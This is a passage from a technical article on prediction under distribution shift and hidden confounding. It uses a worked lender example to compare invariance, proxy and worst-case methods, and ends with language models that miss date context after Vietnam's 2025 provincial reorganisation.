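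The method also penalises directions that have changed harmlessly along with confounded ones. The lender's advertisement caused only covariate shift, but a large η would make the lender discard income as a predictor. If instead the hidden variable affects only Y, the inputs do not change, so the penalty is zero.

Results on real data were mixed but fairly encouraging. One dataset, from the economist Guido Tabellini, relates the economic output of European regions to their history. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues trained on regions that had been rural in the 1850s and predicted output in regions that had been urban. As they increased η, the method put more weight on the quality of early political institutions, which Tabellini had separately argued was a valid instrument. They used labels for about a fifth of the target regions to help choose the settings, so this experiment did not test the method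 without target labels.

They also predicted the area burned by summer forest fires from data on other seasons, autumn bicycle rentals from spring data, and the quality of red wine from data on white. The source error rose steadily with η. The target error in the fire and wine data first fell and then rose, as the lost predictive power began to outweigh the added stability. For wine, every setting they tried beat ordinary regression in the target, while for fires and bicycles some did worse. Using a rule of thumb that needs no target labels, they picked settings that beat ordinary regression in all three, though they have tried the rule only on these datasets.

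### Causal features on real tables

Most developers run none of these procedures, but they might ask an expert which inputs are causes and leave out the rest. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether this helps on 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into domains, such as states. For each task, they picked the features they most strongly believed to influence the outcome, and a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. They trained models on each set and on all features, then tested them in new domains.

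Models that used all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new ones. The causal models also appeared to lose more accuracy in the new domains than the models with all the features did, contrary to what one might expect, though the error bars leave this uncertain.

This is strong evidence against a rule that many people had taken from the theory. It does not refute the theory, because its guarantee of stability applies only to a model that has *all* the direct causes, and nobody records all of them in social data. In the lender example, late payments are a real cause of default, and an expert would rightly list them as one, but a model that uses them alone still loses 4.8 points of accuracy when the industries decline.

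### Extra features as proxies

Reddy and colleagues give a general explanation. If a hidden confounder changes between domains, the recorded causes have no stable relationship to Y, and features that do not cause Y can help predict it by serving as proxies, which are variables that carry information about the confounder.

Suppose the lender also records whether an applicant lives in a factory town, as 90% of people in shrinking industries and 10% of everyone else do. Living there has no effect of its own on late payment or default, so an expert would leave it off the causal list. With this feature, the lender's best rule in the source is to predict default for everyone in a factory town and nobody else, which is right 77.2% of the time. After the share of applicants in shrinking industries falls from 50% to 10%, the rule is still right 75.9% of the time, a loss of 1.3 points compared with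 4.8 without the feature. The default rates for given feature values still change, but by an average of 8 points over the new applicants, compared with 20 without the feature. Adding the feature turns much of the change in P(Y|X) into a change in how many applicants live in factory towns.

Reddy and colleagues then trained five methods on tasks from TableShift, using Nastl and Hardt's feature lists. Two of the methods train XGBoost and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network, in the ordinary way. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training environment, and VREx penalises differences in error between environments. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

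| Method | Source, all features | Target, causal | Target, arguably causal | Target, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| MLP | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Ordinary training did best in the target domain, and every method did better with all the features than with only the conservative causal list. Nearly all of that gain came from adding the *arguably causal* features. Adding the remaining features improved XGBoost by 0.3 points and IRM by 1.9, and made the other three methods slightly worse. Many arguably causal features may be causes that the conservative list left out. The table therefore fits the proxy explanation, but it fits about equally well the view that one should include every plausible cause and not worry much about the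 other features.

These figures are averages over randomly chosen training settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning. Reddy and colleagues also tuned three of the methods, not including XGBoost or VREx, on five datasets. With tuning, Group DRO came close to the ordinarily trained MLP in target accuracy (79.6% compared with 80.9%), but IRM was still far lower at 65.5%.

The IRM result looks more like a failure of training than a fair measure of the method. Its average accuracy in the *source* was only 67.7%, against 83.7% for the MLP. With λ set to zero, IRM is just ordinary training, so choosing the setting with the best source accuracy should have brought it close to the MLP if the search included small enough values. On three of the five tasks, all the repeated runs of IRM had the same accuracy to two decimal places, as would happen if the model predicted the same outcome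 for everybody. On the diabetes task, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was more than 30 points. The lender's useless forecasts show one way a strong penalty could produce such models, but the published results do not show whether that happened here.

### Problems with the proof and the measurements

Reddy and colleagues also claim to *prove* that generalisation under hidden confounding requires learning relationships specific to each environment. Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. It is zero if the two are independent. If E is the environment, I(Y;E) measures how much the distribution of Y differs between environments, and I(Y;E|X) measures concept shift. A standard identity, the chain rule, gives

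I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X).

The left side is the information that the inputs carry about the outcome in the pooled data, and I(X;Y|E) is the information they carry within each environment. Reddy and colleagues start from a correct but longer version, which adds a term for whatever the prediction fails to use. They argue that the shift terms cancel if a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X. Only the information within environments would then matter, so a developer should maximise that and not try to remove differences between environments.

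The terms do not cancel in general. The lender's example meets every condition of the proposition, but with equal numbers of applicants from regions A and B, I(Y;E) is 0.057 bits and I(Y;E|X) is 0.041 bits. The lender's forecasts carry 0.129 bits of information about default, whereas the proposition would give 0.113.

For the case where X causes Y, the proof assumes two inequalities:

I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|X).

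By the chain rule, I(X;E|Y) − I(X;E) equals I(Y;E|X) − I(Y;E). The first inequality means that this quantity is at least zero, and the second that it is at most zero. Both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which the proof was supposed to establish. Reddy and colleagues justify the inequalities by noting which paths in the causal graph are open or blocked, but an open path shows only that two variables may be dependent, not how strongly.

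The lender's example violates the first inequality, and a simpler example violates the second. Let X be a fair coin flip, let U be a hidden binary variable independent of X, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Then Y is 1 half of the time in every environment, so I(Y;E) = 0. But anyone who knows X can work out U from Y, so I(Y;E|X) is positive if U is 1 more often in some environments than in others. It is 0.147 bits if U is 1 with probability 50% in one environment and 10% in another. The proposition requires U to affect X, which it does not do here, but adding a very slight effect would barely change these numbers.

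Reddy and colleagues estimated the shifts in eight datasets and put I(Y;E|X) between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of them, but it cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, which has at most 1 bit of uncertainty to remove. The other three columns of their table imply much lower values by the chain rule, from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.42 for public health insurance. The estimates probably went wrong because the nearest-neighbour estimator was designed for continuous variables. The code they released for the 2026 conference version still computes this table with the same software package.

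Even correct figures would not show that hidden confounding is the cause. Reddy and colleagues infer it from differences in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) between environments. A confounder can make all four differ, but so can a change in mechanism, such as the state rules on food stamps that they mention, combined with a change in the applicants.

They also report a "sign consistency" score to show that accuracy improves when concept shift falls. However, the score measures how often adding features reduces concept shift. Its formula doesn't include accuracy, so it doesn't test that claim.

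The later version does not fix the proof. Slides for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, *When Shifts Happen*, present the cancellation as a theorem, with the same inequalities and accuracy figures. The abstract of the conference paper also keeps the claim that generalisation "requires learning environment-specific relationships".

Relationships specific to each environment *can* still do much better than a single invariant one. In the simulation that reproduced Simpson's paradox, Reddy and colleagues added summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, to the linear regression's features. The regression then found the right direction of the relationship between X and Y, while IRM, VREx and Group DRO got it wrong.

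The linear example with several regions shows why. If the lender adds the regional average of X as an input, the best forecast is 0.4X minus 2.4 times that average. Its expected squared error is 1.8 in every region, whatever the mean of U, while the best single slope for a distant region had an error of 9. The lender needs only enough applications from the new region to compute the average, and no outcomes. But it has to assume that the regions differ because of U. If the mean of W moves by 3 instead, the forecast corrects for a change in U that never happened, and the error is 82.8.

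### When invariance methods should help

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) offered a possible explanation for IRM's disappointing benchmark results well before the work on tables. It compares how much data IRM and ERM need and finds that neither has a clear advantage under covariate shift. It suggests that many of the image benchmarks where ERM had matched its rivals may involve this kind of shift. The paper also proves that when the data include confounders, or features that the outcome causes, IRM can approach a good solution for new environments at a reasonable rate. In tests on four variants of the coloured digits, IRM beats ERM on all except the one built on covariate shift.

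The two sides draw opposite conclusions from confounding, but they are describing different kinds of confounded data. In the coloured digits, the shape of the digit has a stable relationship to the label, and the method only has to find it. The 2020 paper calls finding a representation with such a relationship crucial to IRM's success. The lender's data contains no such relationship. Evidence from American census data suggests that tabular data is more often like the lender's, since adding English proficiency to the records improved predictions in Puerto Rico far more than robust training methods generally have.

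The case for caution about extra features is also stronger than the benchmark averages suggest. A proxy is useful only while its link to the hidden variable holds. Suppose people move until half of the applicants in every industry live in factory towns. The rule that was right 75.9% of the time in the target would then be right exactly half the time, while the rule based on late payment alone would still be right 67.2% of the time. An average over 16 tasks gives little information about this risk if the proxies in those tasks happened to hold.

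In 2023, Cian Eastwood and others proposed a compromise that keeps the unstable features but relearns their meaning in each new environment. Their method uses the stable features to do this without labels, and it requires the stable and unstable features to be independent once the label is known. Reddy and colleagues reported that ordinary training remained competitive with it on a set of medical images that had not been constructed to test such methods. The lender could not use this method because it has no stable feature to start from.

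The lender could still look for signs of trouble in the applications. In the source, 76% of applicants from factory towns have paid late, against 44% of the others. If only the mix of industries changes, a gap remains, at 60% against 40%. If factory towns are no longer related to industry, the gap disappears and both figures are 44%. A lender that saw the gap disappear would have good reason to drop the proxy before any of the new loans came due. This reasoning assumes that industry links factory towns and late payment, and other changes could also close the gap.

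## Estimating or bounding the new conditional with extra data

Reddy and colleagues argue that an extra feature can act as a proxy for a hidden variable, which is why recording whether applicants live in a factory town improved the lender's forecasts. Under the right conditions, the lender can also use such a feature to work out the new default rates before any of the new loans come due.

Suppose first that the lender knows how industry affects late payment and default. It knows that 80% of people in shrinking industries and 40% of everyone else pay late, and it knows all four default rates (90%, 70%, 30% and 10%). It does not know q, the share of new applicants who work in shrinking industries, but it can see that 44% of new applicants have paid late. If only the mix of industries has changed, then

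0.44 = 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.4q,

so q = 0.1. The mixture formula then gives the correct new default rates, 41% for late payers and 12% for everyone else. With 1,000 new applications, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and so does the estimated default rate among late payers.

A lender would be in this position if it had recorded industry on its old loans but could not ask new applicants about it. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, point out that this often happens with sensitive demographic details, which an organisation may collect for training but not have at deployment. Their general formula is

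P_T(y|x) ∝ Σᵤ P_S(y|x,u) P_S(u|x) · P_T(u)/P_S(u).

It multiplies each hidden group's contribution to the old mixture by P_T(u)/P_S(u), the group's new frequency divided by its old one, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. These ratios come from unlabelled inputs, as q did. Statisticians use the same procedure for label shift, with Y in place of U.

### What a proxy adds

A lender that never recorded industry cannot work out the mechanisms from its past late payments and defaults. Those data supply only three independent numbers, since the shares of the four combinations add up to 100%, while the mechanisms and the old mix of industries involve seven. Suppose industry affects late payment as before but has no further effect on default, so that 70% of late payers and 25% of other applicants default in every industry. The old loans would look the same and the lender would again find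 q = 0.1, but these default rates would not have changed, so the lender still cannot tell worlds A and B apart.

Now suppose the lender knows where its past applicants lived, and a labour survey has found that 90% of people in shrinking industries and 10% of everyone else live in factory towns. Suppose also that, among people in the same kind of industry, living in a factory town is unrelated to late payment and default. If T members of a group of N past applicants live in factory towns, then about (T − 0.1N)/0.8 of the group work in shrinking industries. The lender can use this formula for any group it can count.

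| Out of 1,000 past applicants | Number | Live in factory towns | Work in shrinking industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid late | 600 | 380 | 400 |
| Paid late and defaulted | 420 | 330 | 360 |
| Never paid late | 400 | 120 | 100 |
| Never paid late but defaulted | 100 | 66 | 70 |

Of the 400 late payers in shrinking industries, 360 defaulted, which gives the 90% rate. Of the other 200 late payers, 60 defaulted, which gives the 30% rate. The other rates are calculated the same way, although the lender still doesn't know where any particular applicant works.

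This approach relies heavily on the survey to show how closely the proxy follows the hidden variable. Usually nobody has that information, and the published methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### A proxy and a concept

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues add a second variable, which they call a concept. Within each hidden group, X must affect Y only through the concept. In their medical example, X is a patient's raw records, the concept is a physician's summary of the infection, Y is the disease, and the hidden variable is income or some other social condition. The region where the patient lives could serve as the proxy. The method needs the concept and the proxy in the source data, but only the inputs in the target data.

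To see why a concept helps, suppose that a late payment makes default more likely only because the lender then tends to charge a higher interest rate. The interest rate is the concept. Among past borrowers on the high rate, late payment, factory towns and default are now related only through industry. Suppose that 60% of these borrowers had paid late, 50% live in factory towns and 38% fit both descriptions. Suppose also that 60% defaulted, 42% defaulted and live in factory towns, 42% defaulted and had paid late, and 33% did all three. The lender arranges these shares in two matrices:

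A = [1, 0.50; 0.60, 0.38] and B = [0.60, 0.42; 0.42, 0.33].

A describes all the borrowers on the high rate, and B counts only those who defaulted. The lender then looks for numbers λ that make the determinant of B − λA zero. They solve

λ² − 1.2λ + 0.27 = 0,

so λ is 0.9 or 0.3. These are the default rates of the two hidden groups. The calculation works because each group contributes the same matrix to A and to B, except that in B the group's default rate multiplies it. Subtracting λA with λ equal to one group's default rate cancels that group. What remains comes from a single group, and such a matrix always has determinant zero. The corresponding eigenvectors give the share of each group that lives in factory towns, 90% and 10%, which is the information that the labour survey supplied before.

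We can't tell from the calculation which group works in shrinking industries, but we don't need to know, because the formula for P_T(y|x) sums over all the groups.

The method requires that the mechanisms stay the same and that the hidden groups have different default rates. X and the proxy must each have at least as many values as there are hidden groups, and their distributions must differ enough between groups. The concept is probably the hardest requirement to meet. In the original lender example, late payment raises the default rate directly within each industry, which the method does not allow. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are usually untestable because nobody observes U.

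They tested the method on simulated data in which one of two hidden groups grew from 10% to 90% of the population. With 10,000 cases and a noisy proxy, the typical error in the forecast probabilities was 0.194 using the old P(Y|X) and 0.056 using the eigenvalue method. For continuous inputs, they used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs data, and built the causal graph into its structure. Its AUC in the target was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the unadapted model and 0.92 for one trained on target labels. Importance weighting for covariate shift scored 0.33, worse than guessing. An autoencoder without the causal structure scored 0.67, so the gain depended on the assumed graph, which was correct by design because the data were simulated.

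### Several labelled regions

In 2024, Katherine Tsai, a co-author of the earlier paper, and colleagues published a related method called ProxyDA. According to *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), ProxyDA does not need a concept if labelled data with proxies are available from several domains, but it also needs the proxy in the target domain.

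ProxyDA does not try to reconstruct the hidden variable. It looks for a "bridge function", which assigns a score to each combination of input and proxy so that, within every hidden group, the average score equals the outcome rate. For late payers, the lender needs a score h₁ for those in factory towns and a score h₀ for the rest. In the original source, 63.3% of late payers live in factory towns and 70% default. Suppose the lender also has labelled loans from a second region, where a quarter of applicants work in shrinking industries. There 42% of late payers live in factory towns and 54% default. The scores must satisfy

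0.633h₁ + 0.367h₀ = 0.70 and 0.42h₁ + 0.58h₀ = 0.54,

which gives h₁ = 0.975 and h₀ = 0.225. In the new region, 24.5% of late payers live in factory towns, so the average score is 0.41, the correct default rate. The lender never had to know how many people in each industry live in factory towns.

The scores are correct only when averaged over the late payers in a region, and they don't match the default rates of the people they apply to. In the source, 87% of late payers in factory towns default, but their score is 97.5%.

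With many inputs, ProxyDA estimates the bridge function using kernel methods, which compare every pair of cases. Prashant and colleagues found that its training time grew with the cube of the sample size.

### One proxy and one expert per hidden state

Prashant and colleagues try to use only one extra variable, either a proxy or a label that identifies which of several sources each case comes from. If there are several sources, only one needs to have recorded outcomes. With a proxy S and hidden states z, the method has three steps.

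1. Train a network to predict the proxy from the inputs through a narrow layer with one unit per hidden state. The layer outputs P(z|x), and a matrix of learned weights holds P(S|z). Many combinations of the two can fit equally well, so a penalty on the matrix helps to choose between them.
2. Train a "mixture of experts" to predict Y. Each hidden state has its own expert, and P(z|x) determines how much each expert's forecast counts.
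3. In the target, estimate from the inputs how common each hidden state has become, and adjust the experts' weights accordingly.

The proxy must be independent of X within each hidden state, and the states must differ enough in P(S|z) for their rows in the matrix to be linearly independent. The assumption that replaces the concept is that every hidden state has some input at which its probability is at least η, where η is above one half. Prashant and colleagues prove that the recovered P(z|x) then differs from the true one by at most a constant times

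(1 − η)/(2η − 1).

This ratio is about 0.01 if η is 0.99, so the method works well when a few applicants are almost certain to belong to each group. In the lender's case, though, even late payers have only a two-thirds chance of working in a shrinking industry. The ratio is then 1, which puts no useful limit on the error of a probability. A hidden state that coincides exactly with late payment would fit the lender's source data perfectly, and the method would return the old forecasts of 70% and 25%. More inputs help if each one adds enough information about the hidden state.

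Another difficulty is that the second step fits the experts to P(Y|X), which may not determine them. Even with the correct weights, the experts' forecasts a and b for late payers only have to satisfy ⅔a + ⅓b = 70%. The true rates of 90% and 30% satisfy this equation, but so do 70% and 70%. The experts share all their layers except the last, and this sharing narrows the possible solutions when there are many inputs. Comparing default rates inside and outside factory towns would show which pair is right, but the method uses the proxy only in its first step.

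On simulated data with three hidden states, the method was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training. The team also used census data, removing one variable to serve as the hidden confounder. In the three tasks with a proxy, one group's share rose from 5% in the source to 95% in the target. The last three columns give percentage accuracy in the target.

| Task | Hidden variable | Extra information | Ordinary training | ProxyDA | Mixture of experts |
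|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | Recorded proxies | 67.0 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Public health insurance | Age | Synthetic proxy | 77.6 | – | 80.9 |
| Long commute | State | Synthetic proxy | 55.2 | 55.9 | 65.8 |
| Income | State | Several sources | 80.5 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Moved house | State | Several sources | 75.5 | 65.7 | 75.8 |

The largest gain was on the commuting task, where the team generated the proxy themselves. Employment is the only task with proxies from real records, such as whether a person has public insurance. On that task, the method beat ordinary training by 3.9 points but VREx by only 0.7, which is less than VREx's results varied between runs. VREx also had the advantage of training with the true hidden variable. The ProxyDA column is weak evidence of how well that method works, because it needs both a proxy and domain labels, and the team replaced whichever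 was missing with random noise.

### A hidden group that is new

All these calculations assume that every hidden group in the target also occurs in the source. Alabdulmohsin et al. and Prashant et al. both state this condition. If the condition fails, the methods can still return a confident answer.

Suppose that nobody from a shrinking industry applies any more, and that 20% of applicants work in a new industry where 60% pay late. The share of late payers is again 44% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%). The lender would conclude that q = 0.1 and forecast a 41% default rate among late payers. The true rate could be anything from 22%, if none of the late-paying newcomers default, to 49%, if they all do.

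The lender would notice a new group if the share of late payers fell below 40% or rose above 80%, because no mix of the two old groups could produce that. The lender could also check a proxy recorded in the target, such as whether applicants live in factory towns. If only the mix of old industries had changed, the share who do would have fallen from 50% to 18%. The new industry would produce the same 18% only if half of its workers lived in factory towns.

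### Prediction intervals under hidden confounding

Proxy methods usually return a single forecast, but someone who has to make a decision may also want to know how uncertain it is. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding*, derive prediction intervals for a linear model, Y = βX + e, in which a hidden confounder makes the error e correlated with X. They assume that this covariance, K, is the same in every environment. The best forecast in the target is then

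βx + (K/v_T)(x − m_T),

where m_T and v_T are the mean and variance of X in the target. Both come from unlabelled inputs.

In the earlier linear example, Y = X − 3U + ε and X = U + W. If the variance of U is 0.25, then β is 1, K is −0.75 and the variance of X is 1.25, so the forecast is 0.4x + 0.6m_T. Leaving out ε as before, its expected squared error is 1.8 however far the mean of W moves. The old line with a slope of 0.4 has an error of 5.0 when that mean moves by 3. But if the mean of the confounder U moves by 3, the new forecast's error is 82.8. The earlier forecast that used regional averages does well when the mean of U moves and badly when the mean of W moves. The unlabelled inputs can look the same in both cases, so choosing between this forecast and the new one requires knowing which variable moved.

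Estimating β and K separately requires data from environments with sufficiently different input averages. If the model includes an intercept, there must be at least one more environment than there are inputs. García Meixide and Ríos Insua use a Bayesian approach that combines the data with a prior distribution for the coefficients. When the environments are too similar, the estimates depend more on the prior, which avoids the highly unstable values that the non-Bayesian version can give.

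In simulations with two to ten inputs, the method's 95% intervals contained the true outcome 90% to 96% of the time. Intervals from ordinary regression contained it 80% to 91% of the time, and usually did worse with more inputs. The simulations kept the confounder's distribution the same everywhere, as the method requires, so they don't test the kind of shift the lender faces.

They also predicted body mass index in Madrid from lifestyle data collected in Spain's coastal provinces, and 95% of the true values fell inside the intervals. This result is encouraging but covers only one target region, and the method assumes that province affects body mass only through the recorded lifestyle factors. An unrecorded difference in regional diets would violate this assumption.

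### Learning from a few target labels

Waiting for outcomes requires fewer assumptions. The lender needs about 120 outcomes from late payers to establish that fewer than half of them now default. With that many, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the true rate of 41% is about two standard errors below 50%. If 44% of applicants have paid late, collecting these outcomes takes roughly 270 loans, and the lender must approve the late payers among the applicants. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 kinds of applicant, and no lender could wait for 120 outcomes from each. Adapting with few labels therefore works only if the change is simpler than a separate new rate for every kind of applicant.

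Zeng and colleagues use a theorem of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues to describe the trade-off between old and new data. Suppose a fraction β of all the training examples come from the target, and the learner gives their average error a weight α and the average source error a weight 1 − α. Then the resulting rule's target error exceeds that of the best rule in its class by at most

4√[α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)] · s + 2(1 − α)(D + λ).

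The term s measures sampling error and shrinks as the total number of examples grows. D and λ are the input divergence and the joint error, as in the earlier bound. With 20,000 source examples and 32 target examples, ignoring the source (α = 1) removes D and λ from the bound, but the square root is then 25. Treating all examples equally (α = β) lowers it to 1 but barely reduces the contribution of D and λ. Neither choice gives a good guarantee when there are few target labels and a large concept shift.

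In 2024, Zeng and colleagues tested whether using a language model to represent the inputs could help. They wrote each census record as text ("The [feature name] is [value]"), used a language model to convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers called an embedding, and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. For each of their 7,650 pairs of states and territories, they trained on 20,000 source records. They used 32 labelled target records to choose the settings and, in some versions, another 32 to continue training the network.

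To compare 22 algorithms, they counted the pairs on which the best one beat the runner-up by more than one percentage point, and how many of those the embedding method won.

| Task | Without further training | With 32 more target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Moved house | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Even the version without further training used target labels to choose its settings. The counts also don't show how large the gains were. For public health insurance, training on 32 more labels raised the F1 score by an average of 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift, but by 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs. Without those labels, the embeddings did worse there than the ordinary columns with the same kind of network. For income, using all 64 labels to choose settings worked almost as well as training on half of them.

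Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy improved predictions on some tasks and worsened them on others. With further training, it raised the F1 score for predicting public health insurance by 1.4 points on average but lowered the score for predicting who had moved house.

An embedding is computed from the applicant's record, so it cannot reveal an industry that the record leaves out. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that embeddings help by making the source and target relationships more alike, which would reduce λ, but they did not measure this. For the lender with one yes-or-no input, an embedding would take only two values. About 14 of 32 new borrowers would be late payers, and the estimate of the late payers' default rate would have a standard error of 13 percentage points however the lender represented them.

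### Training on simulated drift

If a relationship has been changing steadily, a model may be able to forecast its next change. Suppose the share of applicants from shrinking industries starts at 50% and falls by ten percentage points a year. The default rate among late payers would be 70%, 64%, 58% and 50% in the first four years. Extending this trend would give a forecast of a little over 40% for the fifth year, when the true rate would be 41%. The lender could make this forecast without any outcomes from the fifth year, but it would be too low if the share stopped falling.

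Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a TabPFN-type network to make such extrapolations. They generated about 30 million synthetic training tables from random causal models. In each one, a second random causal model determined how a few of the causal effects changed over time. They hid some of the variables and varied which one served as the outcome, which produced covariate shift, label shift and concept shift. In use, the network takes past cases with their dates and outcomes, and the dated inputs of the new cases.

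On 18 test datasets, the network's average accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. Most of the improvement came from the eight synthetic datasets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the ten real ones, it rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, and the AUC hardly changed, from 0.820 to 0.822. The network's predicted probabilities were more reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.062 on real data instead of 0.083. Its predictions also became less certain the further ahead they were, as they should.

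Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic datasets had stronger shifts on average and that real ones are harder to extrapolate. They also warn that real changes may not resemble their simulations and that the method could not handle large datasets. TabPFN v2 did badly under concept shift in later tests, but it was not trained on the simulated drift, so those tests don't show how well the drift-trained version would have done.

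### Limiting the hidden variable's influence

A developer with no proxy, no target labels and no trend to follow can still assume a limit on how far P(Y|X) has moved. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, treat the source as a biased sample of the target. A case's chance of entering the source may depend on its inputs in any way. Among cases with the same inputs, however, the outcome may raise or lower that chance by at most a factor Γ relative to their average. This is equivalent to

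1/Γ ≤ P_T(y|x)/P_S(y|x) ≤ Γ

for every x and y. Γ = 1 means covariate shift, and a larger Γ allows hidden variables more influence. The method then chooses the predictor h that minimises the highest risk in any permitted target:

minₕ max_T R_T(h).

The worst target is easy to describe when the outcome is continuous. At each input, it multiplies the probability of the outcomes with the largest losses by Γ and divides the probability of all the others by Γ. With Γ = 2, the worst third of outcomes becomes twice as likely and the rest half as likely. Sahoo and colleagues prove that one can find the best predictor by minimising the ordinary average, over source data, of a modified loss:

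L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) max(L − a(x), 0).

Here L is the original loss, and a(x) is a second function that the developer trains together with the predictor to estimate the threshold above which a loss counts as one of the largest. A sufficiently flexible predictor trained this way is optimal for any mix of inputs in the target. A restricted predictor, such as a linear score, also needs importance weights.

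In one of their examples, the outcome at some input is 10 with probability two thirds and −10 with probability one third. The ordinary forecast under squared error is 3.3. The forecast falls to 1.7 when Γ = 1.25, and to 0 when Γ is 1.5 or more, because the two outcomes might then be equally likely.

Their main theorem assumes a continuous outcome, but for a yes-or-no outcome the limit gives a range of possible default rates. To allow for the shrinking industries, the lender needs a Γ of at least 2.06, because the default rate of people without a late payment roughly halves, from 25% to 12%. With Γ = 2.1, the default rate could be anywhere from 37% to 86% for late payers and from 12% to 53% for everyone else. The next table gives the best worst-case forecasts, with their expected squared errors, for three values of Γ. The last two columns use the new mix of applicants.

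| Γ used in training | Forecasts (late, not late) | Error in the source | Error after the decline | Worst possible error if Γ is 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 70%, 25% | 0.201 | 0.213 | 0.332 |
| 1.5 | 55%, 37.5% | 0.221 | 0.211 | 0.269 |
| 2.1 | 50%, 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the limit is wide enough to include the actual shift, the lender forecasts 50% for everybody. These forecasts are less accurate than the old ones both before and after the decline, but no permitted shift can push their error above 0.250. Training with the smaller limit gives slightly lower error than ordinary training after the decline, but 0.020 higher error in the source.

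The forecasts are so cautious because the limit allows for a fall in defaults as much as a rise. For the same reason, the method would not correct the lender's decisions. Predicting default for late payers could be wrong up to 63% of the time, but predicting repayment could be wrong up to 86%, so the lender would keep its old rule.

Many other worst-case methods limit how far the whole joint distribution can shift. Sahoo and colleagues argue that this can make forecasts needlessly cautious for inputs where errors are large anyway. In an example with two groups, such a method lowered only one group's forecast, until the group with the higher expected outcome had the lower forecast. Limiting only P(Y|X) lowered both forecasts. They report that their method also gave a better trade-off between source and target accuracy in tests on hospital stays and mental health surveys.

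The source data do not determine Γ. The lender could compare default rates across regions where it already has outcomes and use the largest change as a rough guide to Γ. A proxy would help more. Suppose the lender had used factory towns to recover the four default rates but did not trust its estimate that q = 0.1, and assumed only that q is below 0.2. The default rate would then lie between 30% and 50% for late payers and between 10% and 15% for everyone else, which would be enough for the lender to start approving late payers.

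## Unstated context as the hidden variable in language models

A language model can condition only on what its prompt contains, and people rarely mention the date, where they live or how much they already know. If the right answer depends on one of these, the missing context is a hidden variable, like the industry that the lender did not record.

### Questions whose answers change over time

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished its 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. For much of the country, the answer to "Which province is this village in?" has changed.

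If a question does not mention the date, the date is a hidden variable. Suppose a reform moved a village to a new province, and 90% of the training text about the village was written before the reform. A model that predicts this text well will give the old province a probability of 90%, and if it always outputs its most likely answer, it will name the old province every time. Someone who asks today needs the new one. If every question states its date, the right answer to each dated question stays the same, so a move from older to newer dates is only a covariate shift.

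Phan and Nguyen (2026) put such questions to 67 models in *ViAdminShift*. Twenty models named the new province for at least half of the test wards when the question began "after the 2025 reorganisation", which the researchers counted as knowing about the reform. When the question gave no hint of the date, 14 of these 20 named the new province alone for at most 11% of the wards. When it began with "as of" and a recent month, six of the 20 did so for every ward. Others improved less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 45% and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20%.

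The date is a fairer cue than the reform because it does not suggest that anything has changed. MiniMax-M3, which failed the knowledge test, went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing which neighbour the province had merged with. When the question gave only the date, it stayed below 10%.

Some of the outdated answers may be reasonable, since someone who gives an address in an abolished district may want an answer based on the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then usually gave the new province first, but DeepSeek still gave the old one for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform. The ambiguity therefore explains part of the result for some models but little of it for others.

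Stating the date cannot help a model that has seen no text written after the change. Of the 26 models that Phan and Nguyen ran on their own machines, 25 named the new province for at most 5% of the wards, however the question began. If a model's training data end before the reform, today's date lies outside the source distribution, so this is covariate shift without support overlap.

Even a model that has the information may not use it. In a follow-up test, Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in at least 68% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Phan and Nguyen designed these comparisons after seeing their first results and ran most of them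 once, but many of the differences are far too large for that to matter. A trained network can fail to use a recorded date, much as the bird classifier failed to use the bird. The date also made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 move some unaffected wards into neighbouring provinces, which lowered their accuracy on unaffected wards by about 20 points.

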